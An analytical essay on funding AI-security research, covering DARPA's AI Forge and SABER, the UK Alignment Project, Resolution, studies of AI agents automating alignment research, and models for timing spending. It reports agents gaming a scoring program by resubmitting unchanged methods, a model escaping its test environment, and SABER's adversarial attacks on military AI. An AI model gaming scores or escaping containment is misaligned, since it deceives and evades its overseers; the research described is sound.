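The idea for the programme goes back to July 2025, when the White House's AI Action Plan called for DARPA to lead research on three subjects together with the National Science Foundation and CAISI. CAISI is now called the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, according to NIST. Before the plan came out, the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, warned that traditional bureaucratic processes risked leaving federal efforts "perpetually behind the curve".

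The three subjects are interpretability, control and adversarial robustness. Interpretability research tries to make an AI system's behaviour understandable to people. Control, as DARPA uses the word here, means getting systems to reliably do what people intend, so it includes much of what others call alignment. An adversarially robust system keeps working when somebody attacks it.

DARPA's *AI Forge*, a report for university teams, contains the first edition of the list, with 15 challenges, five for each subject. One is to build a sandbox, a sealed environment that would contain an AI agent even if the agent were untrustworthy. Another approaches TrojAI's problem differently. Teams would assume that nobody can check all the data that goes into a large model, and look for ways to limit the damage when some of it is poisoned. The report confirms the plan to update the list every six months.

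DARPA has revised its list of challenges at least once. By 25 November the programme's website, run by the company GovSignals, showed a second list with nine challenges.

| Subject | Challenges in June 2026 | Challenges in November 2026 | Example from November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 5 | 2 | Predict emerging failures |
| Control | 5 | 3 | Control AI that does its own research |
| Adversarial robustness | 5 | 2 | Keep AI available after an attack |
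| Assurance | — | 2 | Check scientific results that exceed human expertise |

The June report had no direct equivalent of the challenge on AI that does its own research, and mentioned such systems mainly as a reason for better sandboxes. Adding the challenge seems sensible, given how much research AI now does. The example under assurance was under interpretability on the June list. The separate headings on models that keep learning while in use and on tracing the origins of an AI system's components are gone, but the new headings are broader and may cover some of the same work.

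### How the money reaches a team

Only US universities and military academies can lead a project. According to GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, each may submit one five-page abstract per round, on one challenge. A governing council led by DARPA and the National Science Foundation invites some of the teams to a pitch day and picks the winners. Riverside Research, a non-profit that manages the process, then gives each winner a 12-month subcontract. New rounds should open about every six months.

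These rules keep the selection manageable, since the 129 participating institutions could submit at most 645 pages of abstracts in a round. But a university with several strong AI groups has to choose one of them, so DARPA may never see some good ideas.

The projects are fairly small. The first round capped them at $1.5m each, including overheads, although DARPA had earlier mentioned $750,000 to $3m or more. The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Executes White House Strategy for a New Golden Age*, which reprints a Pentagon statement from October, gives $40m for AI Forge. That would pay for 26 projects at the first round's cap.

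Companies supply computing power and credits for their frontier models, and sit on an advisory board. The benefits Marge lists in return are intellectual property, early software releases, access to talent and help with security clearances. DARPA also offers them a chance to "expand national security credibility". Eight frontier AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies helped to agree the first list at a workshop in January 2026.

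Involving the companies is a reasonable way to find out what they are about to do themselves, a question Fisher said DARPA asks constantly. It also lets them help choose the research into weaknesses in their own products. A company might prefer a problem whose solution it can sell to one whose solution would delay its next release. The agencies taking part limit this, but they probably know less than the companies about what is technically feasible.

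The companies' credits also suit some of the research better than the rest. One of the June challenges asks which mechanisms inside a model cause its decisions. Researchers usually need the model's weights for that, but the first round offered cloud access instead of models that universities could run themselves. A team can study an open-weight model, as TrojAI's did, but it then gives up studying the newest systems, which was much of the attraction.

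Companies might do some of this work anyway, although DARPA justifies AI Forge by saying that these problems have no immediate commercial payoff. That was already debatable for sandboxes in June, and since a model escaped from its test environment in July, AI companies have had an obvious commercial reason to build better ones. They are least likely to work on keeping an agent from leaking information between levels of military secrecy, which the June challenge also covers. Fisher had suggested in 2023 that DARPA might work on this kind of security because industry would get to it later. DARPA may have funded such work elsewhere in the meantime, but the topic took about two and a half years to reach this list.

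### Whether AI Forge is fast

DARPA's AI Forge programme has not delivered so far. GovSignals' *AI Forge Research Forum* shows that the first round had closed by late August 2026, but the programme still had no active projects on 26 August, 13 months after the Action Plan called for it. Even if DARPA made awards immediately afterwards, a 12-month project would still be running in December. In late November the website still gave 23 October as the release date for the next schedule, so the schedule may have been delayed or the page may not have been updated.

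Marge contrasts AI Forge's "6-month venture cycles" with rigid government procurement that takes years. But six months is the time between funding rounds, and each project lasts a year. If the first projects start in January 2027, they will end in January 2028, 19 months after DARPA published the list they are based on. By then DARPA should have revised the list three times. Each revision changes what the next round funds but doesn't affect projects already under way.

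AI Forge mainly shortens the time between noticing a new problem and funding research on it. That could help a lot, since TrojAI started from a plan drawn up in 2018 and was still testing detectors in 2024, whereas no AI Forge project should be working from a list that old. DARPA had to set up the forum, rules and website only once, so later rounds should move faster than the first. AI Forge doesn't speed up the research itself or its adoption much, although winners generally have to release their work under a permissive open-source licence, which makes it easy for companies to use.

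### SABER's near target

SABER, DARPA's programme for testing military AI, deals with target drift by working on machines that are nearly ready. DARPA's *SABER* describes the target as self-driving ground vehicles and drones that the military could deploy within one to three years, or roughly 2026 to 2028 counting from the programme's announcement in March 2025. Researchers can therefore examine the machines instead of guessing what the technology will look like.

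The programme forms a single red team from several contractors and a government group. Some contractors develop ways to make the AI fail, such as a misleading patch placed in the landscape or corrupted training data. They may use hacking or electronic warfare to deliver the attack, as long as the effect is on the AI. Another contractor combines these methods into a toolkit, which the government group uses in exercises lasting at least a week.

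The exercises also vary how much the attackers know about the AI, from complete access to almost none. This matters because earlier demonstrations mostly took place in laboratories where the researchers controlled the data and could look inside the model, according to DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025). An enemy soldier may be unable to use an attack that needs such access.

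Proposals for SABER were due on 6 May 2025. If work began that autumn, the 24-month programme will end in autumn 2027, and the first of the vehicles it was designed for could have been in service for well over a year by then. But the red team will share what it learns with the people running the vehicles, so a weakness it finds in the first few months could be fixed long before the programme ends.

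Someone else would have to make that fix. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), the programme "is not interested in defense", and making the tested vehicles more robust is outside its scope. SABER helps find weaknesses sooner, but the wait for a repair could still be long if it needs a new budget. In the meantime, a commander who knows that a drone is easy to fool can limit it to tasks where a mistake would do little harm.

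The near-term target also rules out language models. DARPA wants small models that recognise and classify things, which is sensible because it expects drones to carry models of that kind. But an AI agent that helped officers plan an operation would be outside SABER's scope, even if the military adopted one before the programme ended.

Secrecy is another drawback. Participants in the exercises need security clearances, and DARPA must approve anything the researchers want to publish. It would be foolish to publish working attacks on vehicles that soldiers are about to use, but self-driving cars may have similar weaknesses, and their makers could learn about them later or not at all.

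DARPA wants SABER's toolkit and methods to become a continuing service for testing military AI. That service may stay useful for longer than SABER's findings about two vehicles. An attack on one drone's camera will go out of date with the drone, but a trained team can move on to the next one if its funding continues.

### Research that takes longer than a year

According to Fisher's 2023 answers, DARPA wants to work on problems that companies won't get to soon, which tend to be difficult and slow to solve, but it also wants shorter programmes. Both aims are sensible responses to fast-moving AI, but a funder can't fully achieve both.

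The AI Cyber Challenge and SABER largely avoid the problem because they build on existing knowledge, so they can move quickly. The contest's teams started with other people's language models and decades of work on program analysis. SABER starts with vehicles that others have built and a kind of attack that researchers demonstrated as early as 2014.

AI Forge is different because DARPA describes the research it wants as foundational but funds it one year at a time. The verified microkernel seL4, which helped to make DARPA's HACMS programme possible, took about 22 person-years, including its code, proof and tools. To do that in one AI Forge project, a university would need 22 people for a year on $1.5m, or about $68,000 each including overheads. It would struggle to hire that many experts in formal proof on any budget, and especially on this one. The comparison is a bit harsh because AI can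 now do some of the work on proofs, but other long projects may not get the same help.

A team can apply again, but GovSignals says a revised proposal has to match the challenges on that round's list. Suppose a problem takes five years and a team has a 70% chance of winning each renewal. After winning its first award, it has to win four more in a row, and the chance of that is

$$0.7^4 \approx 0.24.$$

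Most teams would notice these odds and propose something smaller. The 70% is made up and may be too pessimistic for a team with good early results. But even at 90% per renewal, about a third of such projects would end early, some because the list had changed rather than because the work was going badly.

The National Science Foundation's ordinary grants last longer, so AI Forge doesn't have to fund everything, but it competes for the same professors. The lead researcher on an AI Forge project must spend at least 20% of their time on it for the whole year. A team that wants to continue will be writing its next five-page abstract well before the first project ends.

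## Shortening research with more teams and AI labour

A funder could try to finish a five-year problem sooner by paying more people to work on it at once. How much time this saves depends on how much of the work is serial, meaning each step has to wait for an earlier one, and how much different teams can do in parallel.

Suppose a share $s$ of the work is serial and the funder spreads the rest evenly over $n$ teams. The project then takes this fraction of its original time:

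$$s + \frac{1-s}{n}.$$

(This is Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to calculate how much faster a program runs on several processors.) With $s = 0.4$ and $n = 10$, the fraction is 0.4 + 0.06 = 0.46, so a five-year project still takes 2.3 years. Another 90 teams would save only about three more months, and no number of teams could get the project below two years.

Even this is optimistic, because it assumes that the parallel work divides evenly and that coordinating the teams takes no time. Extra teams also wouldn't shorten delays such as TrojAI's wait for Meta's language models or Safeguarded AI's wait for a finished specification.

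More teams can also improve the odds of success. If 60 independent projects each have a 2% chance of solving a problem, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98⁶⁰, or about 70%. This calculation only holds if the projects are independent. If they all rely on the same mistaken assumption, they will probably all fail.

### The Alignment Project

AISI set up the Alignment Project to get many more people working on alignment in parallel. Its alignment team starts from a "safety case sketch", an outline of the argument a developer would need to make to show that an AI system is safe. The outline has gaps where nobody yet has the evidence or proof. The team tries to restate each gap as a problem that, say, a theoretical computer scientist could solve without first becoming an expert on AI safety. AISI called most of these problems "parallelizable and modular" and thought the existing ones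 could occupy ten times as many theorists.

Some of the work still has to be done in sequence. One idea for supervising very capable AI is to have two systems debate a question in front of a human judge, in the hope that honesty is the winning strategy. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist until this year, described on the 80,000 Hours podcast how OpenAI tested this with human debaters. The researchers found a flaw in the rules, fixed it and tried again, until they reached a flaw they couldn't fix. A dishonest debater could win with an argument so complicated that neither side could locate the mistake. More teams could hardly have skipped those rounds, but now that the flaw is known, many theorists can look for a solution at the same time.

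AISI launched the fund in July 2025 with more than £15m. It offered grants of up to £1m and up to £5m of cloud computing credits from Amazon, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. This was a large sum for a small field whose largest charitable funder, Open Philanthropy, paid for about $12m of technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*.

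More backers later raised the total to £27m, including £5.6m from OpenAI. OpenAI says in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that it wants to support ideas that researchers can pursue outside the leading AI companies. Anthropic, Microsoft and ARIA are also backers.

The fund received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. AISI had planned to answer first-stage applications within a week, which would have meant answering about 160 per working day. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or about one in 13 of those who applied. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1m and averaged about £450,000 if the whole £27m went to the 60 projects.

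The projects draw on mathematics, economics, cognitive science and other fields. LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are studying how rules and incentives could constrain AI systems, including what a system should remember or forget. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a training method whose results should be easier to predict.

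None of these three has to wait for the others, but their results may need to fit together. Irving described two possibilities in an October 2025 talk, which Edmund Lau wrote up as *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment*. If alignment mainly means steering training towards good behaviour, several partial solutions could add up to a working one. If it is more like defending against a clever attacker, one weak part could ruin the whole defence, and partial solutions could create a false sense of security. In the second case, somebody would have to test the combined system at the end, which adds a serial step. Irving also said there was a real chance that none of the projects would work, though he thought good evidence that alignment is hard would still be useful to governments.

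The fund's results so far are difficult to judge. AISI's announcement describes what the teams intend to do, and the number of grants is a poor measure of how much faster alignment research is going. Better measures would be how many of the separate problems the teams have solved and whether any AI company uses the solutions.

AISI originally expected to reopen applications in summer 2026, according to the Alignment Project's *Our priority research areas*. The Alignment Project now says AISI is "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", without giving a reason. AISI still expects to offer other academic grants. Those could matter a lot for the serial part of the work, since a team that makes a discovery with its first grant may need a second to follow it up.

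### Irving's new organisation

Irving announced in *Reflections on AISI* that he was leaving to move back to the San Francisco Bay Area for family reasons. He said he would start a new alignment non-profit and continue advising AISI. He wrote that he had once underestimated how much safety research people could do outside AI companies.

The new organisation, now called Resolution, launched in June 2026 as Sequent (Clark, *Import AI 461*, 2026). It brings together members of AISI's alignment team and Timaeus, a group working on alignment theory. In July it announced a $160m commitment from the charitable funder Coefficient Giving (Pirate Wires, *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment*, 2026). Of this, $52m depends on hiring and computing needs (Resolution, *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*). The other $108m alone is about three times the size of the Alignment Project's fund.

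The Alignment Project spread work across many institutions, whereas Resolution wants to bring different lines of research under one roof. Resolution's founders argue that if separate organisations swap ideas only every six months, and superintelligence arrives within a few years, they will have very few rounds of exchange (six in three years). People who work in the same building can use each other's partial results much sooner, which shortens the serial part of the work.

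The founders also want to be independent of AI companies so that they can speak out if they find only obstacles. But they admit that experienced researchers are scarce and that they may be recruiting the same people as everyone else. If so, some of Resolution's money will move researchers between organisations without increasing their number.

### AI agents with a score to improve

AI agents could ease this shortage. In an August 2026 Anthropic study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked agents to find training methods that correct ten known failures in small language models. The failures included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong) and obeying harmful requests disguised by a jailbreak.

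Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on one failure at a time, for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature and the other agents' results, proposed a method and trained the model for about half an hour on a single chip. A separate program then scored the trained model. The agents weren't allowed to copy answers from a stronger model, and the researchers rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

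The score was the share of the gap between the original model and perfect performance that a method closed. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, which the researchers combined using a geometric mean. With two benchmarks, closing 36% of one gap and 64% of the other would give

$$\sqrt{0.36 \times 0.64} = 0.48.$$

Closing one gap completely and leaving the other untouched would score zero, so an agent couldn't succeed by concentrating on the easiest benchmark.

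For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and on average the agents took 6.4 hours to overtake it. Running an agent cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers earned $150 an hour.

The comparison favoured the agents because they could learn from each attempt, while the humans submitted their ideas without seeing any results. The agents' best score was also the highest of about 150, so luck probably inflated it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and say that researchers at leading AI companies might have done better than their volunteers.

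More impressively, the methods worked outside the tests used to develop them. For all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods the researchers selected for further testing also helped on models up to 4.7 times as large.

Chen and colleagues then gave Claude Sonnet 5 a harder job, improving an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the best version it produced scored 65% in an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. However, the early version had already received some alignment training. Sonnet 5 had also been optimising for that same audit, so the score doesn't show that the model was nearly as safe overall as the released one.

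The researchers caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. None of the 39 became the reported method for a failure. More determined cheating might have been harder to catch.

### AI agents without a score

Much research has no score to improve. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took the central questions from two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about controlling a language model's personality traits, and the other was about detecting when the data in a table no longer resemble the data a model was trained on.

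An agent, again running on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days to write a paper on each question. It had $3,000 of model credit, separate computing power for experiments and full web access. The human papers weren't online, so it couldn't look up the answers. The human authors then graded the agent's work as they would a conference submission.

They rejected both papers, giving the one on personality traits 2 out of 6 and the one on tables 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing crashed computing jobs, but they made poor research decisions. In the personality project, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. In the tables project, the agent tried a few ways to build a detector, failed, and concluded that no such detector could work. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called that conclusion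 "a huge leap".

The agents also had AI reviewers, which found many of the same faults that the humans found. The agents' own review system never accepted a draft, but they mostly responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims. Both agents finished with more than half of their model credit unspent.

Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at runaway speed. The team reran the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw similar failures, but more capable models have come out since, so the result may be out of date.

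Both studies used Opus 4.8, so the difference between their results probably has more to do with the task than the model. In the Anthropic study, people had already decided what to measure and how, while the agents in the other study had to decide what would count as a good answer.

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), written at AISI, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues warn that this is a particular problem for alignment. A developer can't safely give a powerful model the chance to cause a disaster to see whether it would, so researchers have to rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and people may judge that evidence badly. Agents trained to win human approval could therefore make the mistakes that people are least likely to notice, even if the agents aren't trying to sabotage the work.

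The agents may also make the same mistakes as each other. Suppose two safety tests each miss a dangerous model 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, both miss it only 1% of the time, but if they have the same blind spot, both miss it 10% of the time. A funder who replaced 60 human teams with 60 copies of one model would get a lot more work done, but not 60 independent attempts at the problem.

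### What stays slow

Even if AI made research ten times as fast, people would still have to award contracts, test the result independently and get somebody to adopt it. In the invented example below, a defence normally takes seven and a half years.

| Step | Normal time (years) | With research ten times as fast | With all other steps twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing teams and signing contracts | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
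| Research | 4 | 0.4 | 4 |
| Independent testing | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Handover and adoption | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| Total | 7.5 | 3.9 | 5.75 |

The formula gives the same answer for the faster research if $s$ is the share of the lead time that AI doesn't speed up and $n$ is how many times faster the research becomes. With $s = 3.5/7.5 \approx 0.47$ and $n = 10$, the lead time falls to about 52% of the original. Making the research another ten times as fast would then save only about four more months. The funder would gain much more by halving the other steps, which would cut the lead time from 3.9 years to 2.15.

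AI could help with those steps too, for example by drafting contracts or running tests. But it could also make independent testing harder by producing more research than people can check. The experts in Kirgis and colleagues' study needed days to review the agents' work. An agency that received a hundred such papers a month might need many reviewers just to find the good ones.

Some experiments also take a long time, however fast the agents think. In the Anthropic study, five agents produced about 150 scored methods per failure, or about 30 each. If each agent had to wait three days for a result before choosing its next method, 30 rounds would take 90 days. More agents could try more methods in each round, but they would still have to wait three days for the results. Chen and colleagues expect some serious failures to appear only after an AI agent has worked for days, and they suggest looking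 for quick tests that predict the results of slow ones.

A funder who expects faster research therefore has more reason to prepare the contracts, testing and handover early. This preparation would still be useful if research did not speed up.

### Attackers and AI developers speed up too

Attackers and AI companies can use the same AI labour, which could bring the threat forward too. Suppose the threat in the example is five years away. The normal 7.5-year effort would finish two and a half years late, while the 3.9-year version would finish about a year early. But if AI also brings the threat forward to two and a half years from now, the faster effort would finish 1.4 years late. If the threat arrives in less than 1.4 years, the faster effort would finish more than two and a half years late, which is worse than if neither side had used AI.

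Defenders may gain more from AI in tasks whose results they can check, because they can let an unreliable agent try many times and keep only the results that pass. Examples include the software repairs in the AI Cyber Challenge and the proofs in Safeguarded AI.

But attackers can check their results too, since a break-in either works or fails. For software, the defenders' advantage probably comes more from having the source code and being able to search it before release. A repair can also protect everyone who installs it, forcing attackers to find another way in. However, attackers can still use the original flaw until the repair is installed, for example while a hospital is approving the update.

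The reply is weaker for alignment. Bowkis and colleagues point out that companies trying to make AI more capable can usually measure a new model on a benchmark, adjust the training and try again. Alignment researchers often can't measure what they care about so directly. Chen and colleagues also worry that this could make alignment improve more slowly than capability. AI labour could therefore speed up alignment research and still leave it further behind capability research.

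Resolution is betting heavily on automation, but its founders say they "are not confident that automation will work in time". They hope theory can help them discard bad ideas before spending money on experiments. Irving told 80,000 Hours that the right time to slow down AI development was "now".

Funders could also pay people to turn vague worries about AI into good tests. Once a test exists, agents can try hundreds of methods against it for a few dollars an hour each. But each failure needs more than one test, because when Chen and colleagues let agents optimise for a single benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over to other benchmarks.

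## Dividing money between near and distant threats

If a government spends £20m on slow research, it can't spend the same £20m on something that protects people next year. The sceptic's third premise is that the money could buy something faster. Even a programme that delivers years before its threat arrives can still be a poor use of money if quicker work would have prevented more harm.

Most of the theory on how to divide money between near and distant threats comes from people who study existential risks, meaning threats that could kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's future. They were thinking mostly of AI that escapes human control, and of charitable donors more than governments. But any funder of AI-security research faces the same problem of how to spend money on a threat whose arrival date nobody knows.

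### The case for waiting

It is hard to tell what work will help against a distant threat. Ord, an Oxford philosopher, calls this problem nearsightedness in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). Someone who spends a decade on one approach to AI safety may learn that another approach mattered more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway. TrojAI's early focus on image classifiers resembles the first mistake, and ARIA cancelled its machine-learning grant to avoid the second. Ord thought it plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

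Other kinds of work are worth more if they start early. A funder heading in the wrong direction gains more from finding out sooner, and an hour spent recruiting people might produce a hundred hours of work later. Ord also thought that research with many successive stages might need an early start, but he was least sure of this point. The business examples he knew suggested a head start of a couple of years at most, but the post-quantum standards took eight years to choose, which suggests that some research needs much longer.

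In 2014, Ord advised spending the next decade mainly on building up people, money and influence, and leaving most research on specific risks until later. He was then assuming that most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord (2026) gives 2038 as his median date for AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong, with an 80% range from three years to a hundred. With a median only 12 years away, a funder has much less time to wait for better information.

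### Why an unlikely early threat can come first

Threats that arrive late will usually have received far more attention beforehand than threats that arrive early. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) argues that extra work can therefore be better spent on early scenarios, even when they are unlikely. He compares roughly human-level AI arriving within 20 years ("soon") with it arriving in the 50 years after that ("later").

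His argument relies on logarithmic returns. If nobody knows how hard a problem is, even to within a factor of a thousand, doubling the effort should raise the chance of success by about the same amount whether it goes from one project to two or from 100 to 200. One more project is therefore worth about a hundredth as much when there are already 100 as when there is one. In general, the value of a little extra work is proportional to $1/r$, where $r$ is the total effort the problem will have received by the time someone needs the solution.

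Cotton-Barratt compares the two problems by multiplying three ratios:

$$\frac{v_S}{v_L} = \frac{p_S}{p_L} \times \frac{n_S}{n_L} \times \frac{r_L}{r_S}.$$

Here $S$ means soon and $L$ means later. $v$ is the value of a little extra work, $p$ is the probability of facing the problem, and $n$ is how relevant today's work would be to it. He asked researchers at his own institute, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, for estimates.

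| Ratio | Number of estimates | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, soon to later | 8 | 0.22 | 0.17–1.7 |
| Relevance of today's work, soon to later | 5 | 1.5 | 0.5–3 |
| Total effort, later to soon | 5 | 10 | 1.4–30 |
| Work done so far, later to soon | 5 | 3 | 1–10 |

Multiplying the medians gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so extra work to prepare for AI arriving soon is about three times as valuable as extra work to prepare for it arriving later, even though the researchers thought a later arrival was much more likely.

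That calculation assumes that work today has no effect on how much work other people do. Cotton-Barratt also tried the opposite extreme, in which each problem attracts new work in proportion to what it already has. A 1% boost today then keeps the total 1% higher permanently, so extra work has the most effect on the problem with the least existing work. The comparison becomes 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so work on the later problem is about one and a half times as valuable.

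He thought the truth lay between these extremes, and concluded only that neither kind of work was hundreds of times better than the other and that early scenarios probably deserved more attention than they were getting. That caution seems right. The lowest estimates for the three ratios in the formula multiply to 0.12 and the highest to 153, though probably no one person held all the lowest or all the highest. The probabilities are also dated. If "soon" and "later" were equally likely, even the growth calculation would favour the soon problem by three to one.

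Cotton-Barratt also suspected that people avoid work on early scenarios because they don't want to look silly. If AI has a 1% chance of coming soon and doesn't come, the work will look like a waste of time to almost everyone. A programme manager who has to defend a budget in public probably fears looking silly more.

### A worked example

Suppose a threat has a 0.3 chance of arriving early and a 0.7 chance of arriving late, and that each case needs a different defence. By the time each is needed, the early defence will have received 1 unit of effort and the late defence 10, mostly from people who haven't started yet. With logarithmic returns, a little extra effort is worth 0.3/1 = 0.30 per unit on the early defence and 0.7/10 = 0.07 on the late one. Extra near-term work is therefore worth more than four times as much, even though late arrival is more than twice as likely.

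This advantage shrinks as money moves to the early threat. Once effort on that threat reaches about 4.3 units, the marginal value of more effort is 0.3/4.3 ≈ 0.07 per unit, the same as for the late threat. After that, the funder should split new money 30:70 between the early and late threats, in line with their probabilities. So the argument supports catching up on a neglected early threat, but not spending everything on near threats indefinitely.

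The result also assumes that money spent later can make up for work not done today. Suppose instead that the late threat needs 15 years of serial research that has to begin now, and that people will spend only 2 of the 10 units early enough to help. Starting the research now is then worth 0.7/2 = 0.35 per unit, slightly more than near-term work.

The ranking can also reverse if someone else is about to work on the near threat. If AI companies will put 5 units into it whatever the government does, the near-term value falls to 0.3/6 = 0.05.

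| Assumption | Value of near-term work | Value of long-term work |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| Only 2 of the 10 later units can replace work begun now | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| The same, but the long research has a 50% chance of becoming irrelevant | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| Original example, but companies add 5 units to the near threat | 0.05 | 0.07 |

The third row accounts for target drift. Ord's tenfold penalty for nearsightedness would be even larger, cutting the value of the long research from 0.35 to 0.035. Serial research therefore needs to start now only if it is likely to stay relevant. A funder could have argued fairly easily that the verified software behind HACMS would stay relevant, but not that a detector built for one kind of image classifier would.

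The formula is unreliable for very small efforts. It implies that the first bit of work on any problem is almost infinitely valuable, but a week of work on a 15-year problem probably achieves nothing. Cotton-Barratt also warns that assuming different returns could substantially change his conclusions.

### Spending now or saving

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) uses an S-shaped curve instead. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most of what people can. In the paper's model, the chance that AGI's arrival goes well rises slowly with the first efforts, then steeply, then slowly again. A neglected problem may therefore offer poor returns until enough people work on it.

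Cook and Corlouer model a single funder who controls all the AI-risk money held by effective altruists, people who try to do as much good as possible with their resources. Each year the funder spends some of the money on research and some on gaining influence over how companies develop AI, and invests the rest. They then calculate which spending schedule gives the best chance of success, given a range of possible arrival dates.

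They concluded that the funder should usually spend between 5% and 35% of the money each year, whereas the movement was then spending at most 3%. The highest rate was for a hard problem with a median arrival date of 2030. For a problem of medium difficulty with a median date of 2040, the rate was about 12%. The best schedule was typically only 5–15% better than just spending the investment returns, so a funder with a roughly sensible plan wouldn't lose much.

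When Cook and Corlouer gave the funder a tenth of the money, it did better to save until it could afford to reach the steep part of the S-shaped curve. In their model, it was best to spend faster both when research was highly serial and when it was easy to do in parallel. The serial result surprised them.

They also added a "fire alarm", a point at which the funder learns that AGI is close and can spend money on last-minute work. Being able to spend 10% of the money in the final six months improved the result by 36%, and 20% in the final year improved it by 56%. A government could prepare by agreeing which teams would get emergency money and what they would do with it.

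These numbers are rough. The model has about 40 inputs, and Cook says he thought about each for at least five minutes, "sometimes no more". It also leaves out research that other people pay for, which the two consider its biggest weakness. More than half of the $32.3bn they counted as the movement's total wealth belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose company FTX went bankrupt within weeks. They calculate that starting with half as much money would make the result about 31% worse.

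A government agency generally can't invest its budget and spend it ten years later, so the recommended rates don't apply to it directly, but the effect of planning for the wrong date is more relevant. *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (Cook, 2022) considers a funder who is almost certain that AGI will take a moderately long time. If this funder becomes convinced that AGI is coming soon and changes its plan, the result improves by 40%. Correcting the opposite mistake improves it by 20%. In this model, at least, planning for too late a date is worse than planning for too early a date.

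### Whether money can buy speed

The sceptic assumes that money can buy quick results. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), which the research group calls a rough note, questions this. If companies fully automate AI research by the end of 2027, there will be little time to train researchers or build organisations, so a lack of skilled people will limit the work more than a lack of money. Forethought therefore suggests that experts who can start immediately should focus on early scenarios, while funders may achieve more by preparing for somewhat later ones.

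Forethought was thinking of donors with tens of billions of dollars, but a government with £20m could probably still find some fast projects. AISI turned down 41 of the proposals it had shortlisted for its Alignment Project. Unless those were too weak to fund, more money might have started some of them within months. Some useful spending, such as on backups for a hospital or payments to people who repair open-source software, hardly needs researchers.

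But a slower project can still be worth more than a quick one. In an 80,000 Hours interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord says the risk that AI gets there first might cut a five-year project's expected value by a fifth, or even by half. If the project would otherwise achieve ten times as much as a quick one, it is still at least five times as good. The tenfold advantage is hypothetical, and a funder should ask for evidence of it, because anyone proposing a long project has a reason to promise a large payoff.

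### Funding what is useful within two years

Some researchers think most new work should now aim at early threats. In January 2025, LintzA argued in *The Game Board has been Flipped* that recent events, including new reasoning models and the Trump presidency, had made many existing plans for governing AI obsolete. AI has progressed a great deal since then.

Near-term work also leaves a funder's options open. Delaney points out in *What timelines to act on* that someone who prepares for an early threat has time to make a new plan if it comes late, but someone who prepares only for a late threat can't recover the lost years if it comes early. A commenter on Ord's *Broad Timelines* adds that work aimed at early arrival tends to remain useful if AI takes longer, and that the reverse is less often true. Near-term government research also has existing users. DARPA's SABER tests machines that the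 military could deploy soon, so someone can act on its findings.

This position is strong as long as the government pays for work that wouldn't happen otherwise. An AI company already has a commercial reason to stop next month's model from helping criminals. A small water company may have neither the money nor the staff to protect itself, so public money is likely to add more there.

### Protecting research that nobody else will fund

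ARIA backs only programmes it thinks are unlikely to succeed without it. Long-term research often meets this test, because a company can't easily justify paying for a result it may not use for ten years and that its competitors could use too. Irving, who worked at DeepMind before he joined AISI, writes in *Reflections on AISI* that safety work inside AI companies tends to cover a fairly narrow range of strategies. He attributes this to the companies' particular strengths, their culture and some groupthink. He hopes independent organisations will try the strategies the companies leave out.

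However, to justify paying now, a funder has to show that waiting would do harm, not only that nobody else is paying today. Richer and better-informed funders may pay later, which is why Cotton-Barratt expected the later problem to receive ten times as much effort. Forethought agrees that postponing some work for late scenarios would do harm, and gives the example of building up AI safety research in China.

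Ord makes a similar case for long projects from his own experience. He once thought there was no time to write another book about existential risk, because a book takes about five years to have an effect. He now puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so a new book would keep about 80% of its expected value. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to have an effect, it is still the best about half the time after accounting for the chance that transformative AI arrives first.

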